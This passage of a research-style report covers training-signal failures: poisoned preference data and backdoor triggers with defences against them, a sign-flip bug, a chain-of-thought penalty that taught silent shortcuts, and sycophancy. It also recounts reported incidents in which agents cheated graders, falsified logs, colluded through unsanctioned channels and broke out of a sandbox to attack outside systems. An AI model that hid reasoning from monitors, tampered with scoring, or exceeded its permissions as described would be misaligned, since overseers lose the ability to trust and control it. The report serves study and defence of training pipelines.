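and each refusal gets about −0.4. If all eight refuse, every reward is the same and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Guo and colleagues therefore tried out candidate prompts on other models and kept those on which the models sometimes complied.

About 200 such prompts, roughly 2% of the data, were enough for the attack to work. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights gave harmful answers to 67.1% of triggered requests after poisoned mathematics training, compared with 15.6% after clean training. Its mathematics scores were almost identical either way. In the same study, the attack was hardest to carry out through poisoned human feedback and easiest through ordinary fine-tuning. The main weakness of the attack is its trigger, a long set of instructions that a person reading the prompts would probably notice.

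*Hail to the Thief* (2025) identifies a related problem in training that is split across strangers' computers. GRPO applies the same score to every token in an answer, so if a participant submits a correct solution with unwanted text in the middle, the update reinforces the unwanted text along with the solution.

### Agreement between raters

To guard against a dishonest rater, Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers, which would stop a lone attacker from controlling both the trigger and the label.

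Comparing two people's rankings is less decisive because honest raters often disagree. If each honest rater picks the harmless answer 90% of the time, two of them agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs. Suppose that 212 of 42,500 comparisons are poisoned, and a developer has second raters redo a tenth of the full set. They would disagree with the first rater about 780 times, but only about 17 of those disagreements would come from poisoned pairs. Someone who read all 780 might notice the same odd word recurring, but no one could detect the poisoning from the overall agreement rate.

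Tracking how often each rater agrees with others works better against someone who lies all the time than against someone who lies occasionally. A constant liar's agreement would drop to about 18%, while a rater who lies on one comparison in twenty would still agree with others about 79% of the time. The attacker can also choose comparisons where a lie is hardest to notice, which is why Fu and colleagues preferred to swap pairs of similar overall quality. Second ratings are useless if the raters work together or if an insider edits the labels afterwards.

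Automatic detectors have so far done poorly at finding suspicious pairs. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested detectors that look for pairs with unusual reward scores in feedback for image generators. When set to a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean pairs, the detectors caught at most 8.6% of the poisoned ones, compared with the 5% that random flagging would have caught.

### Trusted comparisons and training that tolerates errors

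A developer can have trusted staff label a few thousand comparisons, keep them out of training, and test the reward model on them. This test would catch poisoning without a trigger, which has to corrupt many labels to work and lowers accuracy on all kinds of prompts. It would have missed every reward model in the table above, because their accuracy on ordinary prompts was normal.

Testing the reward model on held-out data from the original collection would be worse than testing it on newly labelled pairs, because the held-out data would also contain poisoned comparisons. A corrupted reward model would score higher for agreeing with them.

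Some training methods try to tolerate wrong labels without finding them. Most assume that errors are random, but a backdoor concentrates them on one kind of prompt. Fu and colleagues tried a version of DPO built for noisy labels, and it cut the attack's average effect only from 30.0 to 28.6 points. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, assume a deliberate attacker. For a simplified class of models, they show that swapping a label shifts the gradient by a fixed amount that depends on how much the two answers differ. The developer can therefore work out in advance which swaps would do the most damage and drop those pairs, whether or not their labels have been swapped.

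The method loses some honest data, often the clearest comparisons, and the developer has to guess how many labels the attacker could have swapped. It also limits how far the weights can move overall, but this limit is loose where the data contains little information, as with a rare trigger.

### Searching for words that reverse the scores

The developer can also test the reward model directly for a trigger, by adding a candidate word to many prompts and checking whether harmful answers start to score higher than harmless ones. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so trying each one on 100 pairs of answers takes 6.4 million scores. This is feasible and would probably have found SUDO. There are about 33 trillion possible three-token triggers, which is too many to try. But the reward model can only have learned a trigger from its training comparisons, so the developer can limit the search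 to words and phrases that occur there.

The same test can also be applied to DPO models, using the score that their own probabilities define. It may be more sensitive than reading their outputs, because the models in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* had learned the poisoned preference but seldom acted on it.

A word search would miss a trigger that consists of a topic or a situation. It would also raise false alarms, because some words legitimately change which answer is better. The search may not need to find the exact trigger, though. Fu and colleagues trained models to become unhelpful when the prompt gave the year as 2024 or 2025, and the models also became unhelpful for 2026 and 2027, which had never appeared in training. Blocking only the original two years would therefore not have disabled the backdoor.

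Developers without the training data have to guess the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) trains a poisoned model to propose its own trigger, but almost none of the early guesses produced a useful signal. The method therefore stores the rare good guesses and trains the model on them again.

### Separate reward models

If a developer trains several reward models on different comparisons, a lone attacker may corrupt only one of them, depending on how the developer divides the data. Splitting 212 poisoned comparisons at random among four reward models gives each about 53, and all the triggered comparisons in each set still favour the harmful answer, so the models might agree on the wrong score. Splitting by rater puts all 212 in one model's training data and leaves the other three models clean.

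The corrupted reward model's scores will differ from the clean models' scores only on prompts that contain the trigger, which ordinary tests don't include. But if the developer reuses the raters' prompts for reinforcement learning, prompts with the trigger will appear during that training, and the developer can log every conflict between the scores. Using the median score would also keep one corrupted model from setting the reward.

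Splitting the comparisons leaves each reward model with less training data, which makes it less accurate. An attacker with accounts in most of the groups, or an insider who edits the comparisons before the split, can still corrupt enough reward models to outvote the rest. A backdoor in the base model they all start from could affect every reward model.

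## Reward errors: a reversed sign in 2019 and a misapplied penalty in 2026

Even when every rater is honest, the developer's code can turn their judgements into the wrong updates. In 2019 a bug at OpenAI reversed the sign of the reward in an early experiment on training language models with human feedback, and the model learned to write the kind of text that its raters had marked as worst. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the bug in one paragraph near the end.

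### A score minus a penalty

The team fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights. In the experiment on sentiment, the model read a short excerpt from a book and wrote the next 24 tokens. Raters saw four possible continuations and picked the most positive and happy one. The team trained a reward model on these choices, then trained the policy to maximise

> R = r − β × ln(π / ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for a continuation, π is the probability the policy gives it, ρ is the probability the original model gives it, and β is again the strength of the penalty. The average of ln(π / ρ) over text the policy writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the original model and is zero when the two are identical. If the policy gives a continuation a probability of 0.02 and the original model gives it 0.005, the ratio is 4 and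 its logarithm is about 1.4. With β at 0.1, the penalty lowers that continuation's score by 0.14.

In the sentiment runs, the software adjusted β to hold the KL divergence at about 10. The trained model typically gave its own continuations about 22,000 (e^10) times the probability the original model gave them, which is a factor of about 1.5 per token over 24 tokens.

The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it trained on. Without a penalty, a policy drifts towards strings that the reward model wrongly scores highly. One of the paper's examples of this contains the phrase "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The team also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the raters judged only the mood of a continuation.

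### Two sign changes

The team introduced the bug while reorganising its code. It flipped the sign of the reward, which Ziegler and colleagues say would usually produce incoherent text. Reversing all of R also reverses the penalty, so the policy would earn reward for moving away from natural language. But the same bug also flipped the penalty's own sign, which cancelled the first reversal of the penalty and left only the score reversed.

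| Sign error | What training maximises | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| None | r − β × KL | Natural, cheerful text |
| Penalty only | r + β × KL | Gibberish that scores well |
| Whole reward | −r + β × KL | Gibberish that scores badly |
| Both | −r − β × KL | Natural text that scores as badly as possible |

Raters were instructed to treat sexually explicit or offensive content as strongly negative, even if its tone was positive. The policy therefore quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the excerpt it was continuing.

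The odds formula from the discussion of poisoned feedback shows why the text stayed fluent. Suppose the original model is 10,000 times less likely to produce an explicit continuation than an ordinary one, and the reward model scores the explicit one 2.2 lower. With β at 0.25, correct training would make it another 6,561 times less likely. The reversed reward makes it 6,561 times more likely, which raises its probability from one in 10,000 to about 40%. A string of random tokens starts out so improbable that the same multiplier makes no practical difference.

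The team was asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line. With such a mechanism, any rater could have stopped the training run.

That safeguard requires raters to see what the model is currently writing. In some of the team's experiments they did, because the team kept collecting ratings while the policy trained. Their ratings alone could not have fixed the model, because honest low ratings for explicit text would have taught the reward model to recognise it better, and the reversed reward would then have steered the policy towards it more accurately. But the paper recommends collecting future ratings in batches, with the reward model frozen while the policy trains. Batches simplify the software and make it easier to control the quality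 of the ratings, but the raters don't see the policy's new writing until each round of training ends.

The team was also lucky that the fault was so conspicuous. In its summarisation experiments, it told raters to mark down summaries with information that wasn't in the source. Reversing that reward would have favoured fluent summaries with invented details. The original model's summaries were accurate in only 6 of 30 cases on each of the two datasets, so someone reading the output might have attributed the invented details to a weak model.

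The summarisation experiments went wrong in a different way, without a bug. Raters preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles, but they also preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human-written summaries, 97% and 89% of the time. The model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters checked for copying because it was a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. The 96% figure would have been much harder to interpret without the three-sentence comparison.

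### Google's misapplied penalty

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Developers monitor it for signs of shortcuts, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

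A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest attempt earns 0.4 on average and a shortcut earns 1 before any penalty. The penalty subtracts 1 and applies to 90% of the shortcuts that the model discusses but only 20% of those it doesn't. A discussed shortcut then earns 0.1 on average and a silent one earns 0.8. Training would reduce open shortcuts, as the developer wanted, but would favour silent shortcuts over honest work.

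Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives measurements from the run (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*), which was small and not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, and features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

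Silent shortcuts increased whether one uses the 61% or the 26% figure, though neither is a direct count of shortcuts. The table starts from 100 shortcuts and applies Google's figures for the share that were silent.

| | At the start | At the end, if all shortcuts rose 26% | At the end, if discussed shortcuts fell 61% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed | 89 | 80 | 35 |
| Silent | 11 | 46 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 126 | 55 |

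The first reading, on which silent shortcuts quadrupled, is probably more accurate because it relies on what the model did and not on the words it used.

In a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often, but weaker evidence that it increased the number of shortcuts, since a model may find more of them during training anyway.

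The 2019 bug made the model visibly worse at what the team wanted, whereas Google's fault improved a measure that developers would naturally watch, which is how often the model discussed shortcuts. That frequency would have fallen steadily, just as it would if the model had become more honest. The fault also makes itself harder to investigate, because it damages the reasoning that developers monitor to find out what the model is doing. Google's stated policy, which the newsletter writer thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal.

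### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI disclosed a related mistake on 7 May 2026. During reinforcement learning, some graders (language models that score another model's work) had access to the chain of thought as well as the answer. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training* lists GPT-5.4 Thinking and several versions of OpenAI's Instant and mini models among those affected. OpenAI found the mistake by running a new automated detection system on past training runs.

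Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw a draft of the disclosure and published its own assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, which puts the affected grader's share at 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI had two main reasons to think that the exposure did little harm. First, a grader that saw the reasoning agreed with one that didn't about as often as two graders without access, given slightly different prompts, agreed with each other. Second, OpenAI's measure of how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found this measure unaffected, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

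The review mostly accepts this, and estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the discovery would have caused. The remaining concern is about rare behaviour. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marked it down only in those. They would make up 1.5% × 0.1% of all episodes, or about one in 67,000. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish without losing it, and neither of OpenAI's measurements would change noticeably. Redwood Research puts the chance that the training suppressed something of this kind at perhaps 3%.

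Comparing graders can't settle whether seeing the reasoning affected their judgements, because graders already disagree with one another. If a slightly different prompt changes 3% of their judgements, a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning couldn't be distinguished from that variation. A small effect could still matter in a long enough run. The review guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens. A 1% effect on 1.5% of them would reach 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI keeps the real figure secret for commercial reasons.

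OpenAI also deliberately graded reasoning in several experiments, all but one of which involved more affected samples than any released model. The properties it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. Redwood Research considers this evidence compelling for those properties but notes that rare admissions of bad intentions might be affected differently. It adds that the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

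Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists three similar mistakes by Anthropic. In the most recent, a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. The second was a separate, smaller exposure near the end of Opus 4.6's training. The third involved a miscommunication about Opus 4.

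The 8% measures exposure rather than harm, because a reward function can receive the reasoning without responding to it. It is still more than five times the share that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research mainly criticizes Anthropic for not changing its process after the first technical error to prevent the second.

A model's reasoning may not stay honest even if graders never see it. Training on answers alone can change how a model reasons, and a model that learns from an earlier model's output may inherit its habits. Redwood Research thinks either effect could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI.

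### GPT-4o and the mix of rewards

A reward can also go wrong when every part of it works as designed. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it too agreeable. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

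An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer gets 1.0 from the main reward and 0.2 from users' ratings, while a flattering one gets 0.4 and 0.9. With the main reward alone, the candid answer scores 0.6 higher. With equal weights, the candid answer gets 0.60 and the flattering one gets 0.65. The flattering answer scores higher once users' ratings make up more than about 46% of the total weight, although nobody has changed how either reward scores an answer.

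Before launch, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and gave more weight to the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was very unlikely to reveal a problem with the new reward, because both depended on what people liked in the moment.

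OpenAI changed this reward deliberately, so the episode is less like tampering than a flipped sign. But in both cases, the developer's evidence didn't show what the model had learned to pursue.

### Testing the reward code on known answers

The easiest check is to run the reward code on a few examples where the right result is obvious. For the 2019 experiment, one test would take a cheerful continuation and an explicit one that were equally probable under the original model, and confirm that the cheerful one gets the higher reward. A second test would take two continuations with equal scores, one of which had become far more probable under the policy than under the original model, and confirm that this one gets the lower reward.

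If both signs were flipped in the final reward, the code would fail the first test and pass the second. The result would be different if one of the flips came later, in the code that turns the reward into an update. Testing the whole path is therefore safer, by running a single update and checking that the cheerful continuation has become more likely.

The 2019 bug came from reorganising code, which should leave the code's results unchanged. A developer can therefore check the new code against the old by saving the old code's rewards for a thousand examples and requiring the new code to reproduce them.

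Accidental grading needs a different test, in which the developer puts a distinctive string into the reasoning and searches for it in the text that reaches the grader. The result doesn't depend on noisy scores, because the string is either present or absent. This test would catch the exposure before training began, whereas OpenAI's scan found it in runs that had already finished.

These tests are harder to maintain when a developer has a huge number of training tasks, each with its own scoring code. According to *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, Anthropic was creating training environments in spring 2026 faster than it could check them. In April it began a pause of about a month on all changes to the environments it used for production models. It found some kind of problem in more than 10% of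 them. Its human reviewers had also dismissed some real warnings as false alarms.

This kind of test would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because the code did what OpenAI intended. To catch the flattery, a test would have needed examples of it labeled with the correct preference, and someone would first have had to see flattery as a risk.

### Alarms and reading during the run

Developers also plot the reward and the KL divergence while a model trains, and can set an alarm for unusual values. A KL alarm would catch a sign error that produces gibberish, because the policy moves rapidly away from the original model. It would probably not have gone off for the 2019 bug, because the KL penalty still worked and the automatic adjustment of β could have held the divergence near its target.

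A reward alarm should track the score as it leaves the reward model, before any other code changes it. Such an alarm could have caught that bug. The team scaled the reward model's scores so that the original model's text averaged zero. The average rises above zero in a normal run and would have fallen below zero in the reversed run. The reward after the sign change, which the optimiser uses, would have risen in both.

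For a fault like Google's, the alarm has to measure something that the penalty doesn't affect directly, such as features of the finished solutions. Alarms based on the chain of thought can work well as long as nothing trains the model to censor its chain of thought. OpenAI used one to monitor a training run in which two ways of cheating spread to nearly all the tasks, and both showed up as large spikes.

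People who read samples can notice problems that no alarm was built to detect, and one page of the 2019 model's output would have revealed its problem. According to Xataka, Anthropic caught a subtler reward error in February 2026 while training Mythos Preview. A reward meant to encourage honesty gave higher scores for caveats, so the model learned to add too many. The model also addressed comments to a reviewer on tasks that had no reviewer. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier and changed the training environment before continuing.

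Reading a model's outputs is less effective against shortcuts the model doesn't mention, because the reader has to detect the cheating from the solution alone. Readers also need the authority to stop a training run or a release. The raters in 2019 had no way to stop the run, and OpenAI overruled the testers who had doubts about GPT-4o.

### Training again without the suspect term

The most informative check is to repeat the training without the suspect part of the reward and compare the two models. Google's comparison linked the model's silence to the penalty, and OpenAI's second run of GPT-5.4 Instant is its best evidence that accidental grading had little effect on that model. Retraining is also the most expensive check, and it works only if the developer suspects the right part of the reward.

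Comparing a single pair of runs can mislead because the results of reinforcement learning vary by chance. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences. When one model trained on 2,500 comparisons performed badly, they attributed this to randomness rather than the small amount of data. A developer who sees a modest difference between two runs should repeat both before attributing it to the reward.

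Some researchers hope to directly measure the pressure from each part of training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for identifying which training pressures make a trait more common. This could help a developer decide which term to remove before paying for a second run. The developer would still have to choose which traits to measure, and OpenAI was not measuring flattery in April 2025.

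## OpenAI models rewarded in training for cheating

Training can reward a model for cheating even when nobody has tampered with the feedback and the code works as its author intended. If the model finds a way to pass a task without doing it, the update reinforces that behavior. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that this had happened repeatedly while training a research model it never meant to release. The model had earned rewards for copying hidden answers and for getting around the limits of its training environment. Its agents (copies of the model working with tools) had also learned to pass information to one another through channels OpenAI hadn't provided.

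In July, agents running mostly this model escaped an isolated test environment, worked together and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. This happened during an evaluation, which scores a model without updating its weights, so any cause in the training signal must lie in earlier training.

### Reward hacking and reward tampering

*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* defines reward hacking as behaviour that an imperfect reward function scores highly but its designer would have wanted to score low. Suppose a coding task gives a reward of 1 for the right output on ten tests. A model that looks up the ten expected outputs and prints them gets the full reward, even though the scoring program has worked correctly. In reward tampering, the model interferes with the scoring itself, for example by rewriting the program to always return 1.

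*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs, such as giving an unaltered scoring program a false record of the model's actions. The paper examines when an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper, meaning that tampering helps it achieve another goal. An agent that plans to maximise whatever its future reward function returns can gain by replacing that function with one that is easier to satisfy. An agent that judges its plans by its current reward function lacks this incentive, because the replacement would lead it to do worse by the current function. Even so, training can reinforce tampering that begins by accident.

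Developers, including OpenAI, often use "reward hacking" for both rewriting the scoring program and looking up the answers. But the two problems need different defences, since locking the scoring program only stops a model from rewriting it.

### From flattery to a rewritten reward

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether mild cheating could lead to tampering. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded progressively worse behaviour, from agreeing with a user's politics to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it a task absent from its training, in which it could edit the code that computed its reward.

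The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14%. In seven of those, it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 attempts. Training the first model to stop flattering users made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

The tasks were artificial and made cheating easy, and 0.14% is a low rate. But if training had continued on the last task, those 45 attempts would have received the highest rewards, and the update would have made similar attempts more common.

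### How cheating earned a passing score at OpenAI

One of OpenAI's training tasks asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing it. The agent could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with those of its own version. It found a flaw in this setup, got access to the library and copied it into its submission. The grader correctly found that the submission matched the library and gave a high reward. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agent had considered in its reasoning whether this was allowed, then concluded, "We just need solve. Fine."

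OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes another task, in which an agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site with a particular update time. The site had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that it had more control over the machine than OpenAI had intended, used that control to change the time, and earned a reward.

Broken tasks like this can teach cheating more strongly than ordinary ones. Take GRPO, the method described earlier that compares each attempt with the rest of its group, and suppose that one attempt in a group of eight cheats successfully. If four others solve the task honestly and three fail, the average reward is 0.625 and the spread is about 0.48, so the cheating attempt gets

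> (1 − 0.625) / 0.48 ≈ 0.8

and so does each honest solution. If the task is impossible, the other seven attempts all fail and the cheating attempt gets about 2.6. The push towards cheating is then more than three times as strong, and there is no honest solution for the update to reinforce alongside it.

Agents also began communicating with each other when they couldn't complete a task. On 12 May an agent in training needed a database file it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, and left a note on a shared server asking for it. OpenAI had not enabled communication for this task. In other cases agents left notes as a form of memory, and agents that found the notes inferred that they could collaborate. OpenAI believes the habit generalised from other training, in which models share work through an official tool and benefit from doing so.

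OpenAI later searched the reasoning from past training for these behaviours. Models probed the environment more often over the course of a run that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Most of the cheating was simpler, such as finding answers on public websites.

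collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes a separate set of about 18,000 posts on a little-used German-language wiki, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's pooled answers to a web research task. Its researchers could not tell whether this was training or testing. If it was training, and the shared answers earned rewards, the update would have reinforced the sharing.

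### The 198 unsolved tasks

The July evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 cybersecurity tasks. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board came from those 198. Comparing the rate per task gives

> (0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other.

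Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the agents' conduct as an extended form of reward hacking. Their behavior closely resembles actions that earned rewards in training, where agents that couldn't finish a task looked for tools they weren't supposed to have and for help from other agents.

But the figures don't show how much it mattered by itself that the tasks were impossible. The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the message board, and they probably work longest on tasks they can't solve. OpenAI had also let some of them reason far more than its products allow.

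The number of impossible tasks may be higher than 198. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of tasks are impossible. They count a task as impossible if nobody can solve it by exploiting the specified flaw. OpenAI's grader didn't check which flaw an agent had used, so models may have got correct answers to some of these tasks in other ways.

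### The same score for admitting failure and getting caught

Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined how the July evaluation scored agents. An agent that couldn't solve a task received the same failing score whether it admitted this or got caught cheating. Knox thinks this is probably one reason for the agents' behaviour, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of a Fortune article from October 2026.

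The agents knew that cheating was against the rules. METR reports that their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. On an impossible task, however, an agent that followed the rules would also fail, so cheating could not lower its score.

The scores in July could not have trained the agents, so Knox's point helps to explain what they learned only if training tasks used similar scoring. In that case the incentive is easy to calculate. Suppose a pass earns 1, cheating passes with probability p, and the developer catches every cheat that doesn't pass. Let c be the penalty for getting caught and h the credit for admitting failure. On an impossible task, cheating earns more than honesty whenever

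> p − (1 − p) × c > h

If honesty earns nothing and getting caught carries no penalty, any chance of success makes cheating worthwhile. If passing earns a reward of 1, the penalty that makes cheating worse than honesty has to be more than 0.25 when cheating passes 20% of the time, and more than 1 when it passes half the time.

Giving credit for honesty also works, but it can teach a model to give up. When this credit, h, is 0.3, a model earns more on average by declaring a hard task impossible than by attempting it honestly with a 20% chance of success. A developer that knows which tasks are broken can avoid this by giving the credit only on those tasks.

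OpenAI says it is expanding its use of graders that assess how a model completed a task. These graders reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI is also building training tasks that teach models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources and to stay within their permissions when they come across exposed passwords or persuasive agents.

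### Where OpenAI's and METR's accounts differ

OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, but METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. Many had already worked out how to produce answers the scorer would accept, but they expected it to check the record of their actions and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI also acknowledges this reasoning, and says some agents continued for days after they had a correct answer. The version of the scorer OpenAI used didn't check the record, so the extra effort didn't improve their scores.

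In Everitt and colleagues' terms, looking up an answer is reward hacking, while falsifying the record a scorer reads is an attempt to tamper with the scorer's inputs. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied showed clear interest in altering these records.

The two accounts conflict more directly on whether any agent succeeded. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. METR found false entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave it (about 7%), all of them small, obvious tests of the technique. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use different logs from the ones METR received, but neither account says whether they do. METR also warns that it relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and could have missed subtler changes. OpenAI and METR agree that the agents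 that made these attempts were mostly trying to deceive automated graders, not people.

METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so the only evidence about training comes from OpenAI, which withheld some details of how it had trained the model.

### What remains unproven about the cause

OpenAI has good evidence that some cheating earned rewards and that cheating became more common during training. It has weaker evidence that these rewards caused the behaviour in July, and says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed". A model gets better at finding flaws as training goes on, so some of the increase could come from greater skill. The most informative experiment would be to repeat the training without the exploitable tasks and rerun the evaluation, but OpenAI has not reported one.

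*Steering RL Training* recommends that a controlled test of this kind start with a model that hardly ever cheats and include no hints at a wrong answer, so that any cheating at the end must come from the training.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated the start of the incident with groups of 70 to 100 agents, using models that included Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. As in the original incident, agents that couldn't finish their task asked for help on a channel nobody had assigned to them. OpenAI's training runs may have made this first step more likely, but models can take it without them.

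Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, gave Scientific American a simpler explanation: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." That explains some of what happened in an evaluation built around hacking, but not the training episode with the social media post, where the task had nothing to do with security.

It is also unclear what objective the model learned. An agent that wanted only a high score for itself would have little reason to help others, yet some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Many of these agents thought they would fail anyway, so their behaviour doesn't rule out an interest in their own scores. To test whether a model pursues reward itself, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) proposes giving it contrasting beliefs and measuring how its behaviour changes.

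### Anthropic's experiments with known shortcuts

Controlled experiments at Anthropic give better evidence that rewarded cheating can spread to other behaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues trained a pretrained model on documents that described ways to cheat on coding tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew could be cheated in these ways.

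As the model learned to cheat on the tasks, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded and that had nothing to do with passing tests. When researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses involved reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts.

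Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Three changes did reduce the spread:

- preventing the model from earning rewards by cheating
- using a wider variety of situations in the safety training
- telling the model in the prompt, during training, that cheating on these tasks was acceptable

The last of these cut the other misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks. One explanation is that a model rewarded for forbidden cheating could learn either to use that shortcut or something broader, such as to break rules when doing so is rewarded. Both earn the same reward, as with the doors in the red-door maze. If the prompt permits the shortcut, using it no longer breaks a rule, so the broader lesson gets much less reinforcement.

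A developer might use such a prompt on tasks whose loopholes it hasn't found. But the prompt doesn't stop a model from learning to cheat, and training with it would still have rewarded OpenAI's model for getting around its environment's limits.

Financiarul describes another Anthropic experiment that is closer to the July incident. After a model was repeatedly rewarded for using known shortcuts, it was more willing to break rules in new simulations. In a cybersecurity exercise, it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers.

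How far cheating spreads seems to depend on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning. When they fine-tuned models on examples of cheating, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models began cheating on other coding problems much more readily than the Qwen 3 models did. Anthropic's percentages are therefore evidence that such changes can happen, but a poor guide to how large they would be in another company's model.

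### Reviewing training tasks for unintended solutions

The most direct remedy is to fix the tasks before a model trains on them. A reviewer can first complete each task with the same tools the model will have, to confirm that an honest solution exists. This check would have shown that the social media site had no way to set the time. The reviewer can then submit an empty or obviously wrong answer and check that it fails. Finally, a person or another model can try to pass without doing the work, and the developer can close any loopholes they find.

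Repeated failures don't prove that a task is impossible, just as clean random tests don't rule out a rare trigger. A model with a 1% chance of solving a task on each attempt would fail 100 times in a row about 37% of the time. A person who understands the task may be able to tell faster whether it can be solved.

According to Financiarul, developers now run tens of thousands of training exercises at once and rely on other models to set up and monitor many of them. Steven Adler, who formerly led safety and policy work at OpenAI, told Fortune that this growth has made it harder to check every task for exploits. Anthropic's ordinary process had failed to catch any of the faulty environments that the company found during its month-long pause.

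A task can also break after it passes review. OpenAI attributes some of its impossible tasks to unstable infrastructure and subtle configuration errors. In May, an agent without internet access got a spreadsheet task that depended on online files. Developers need to keep checking during training that tasks can be solved honestly, and to read the episodes when a task that nobody could solve suddenly starts to pass.

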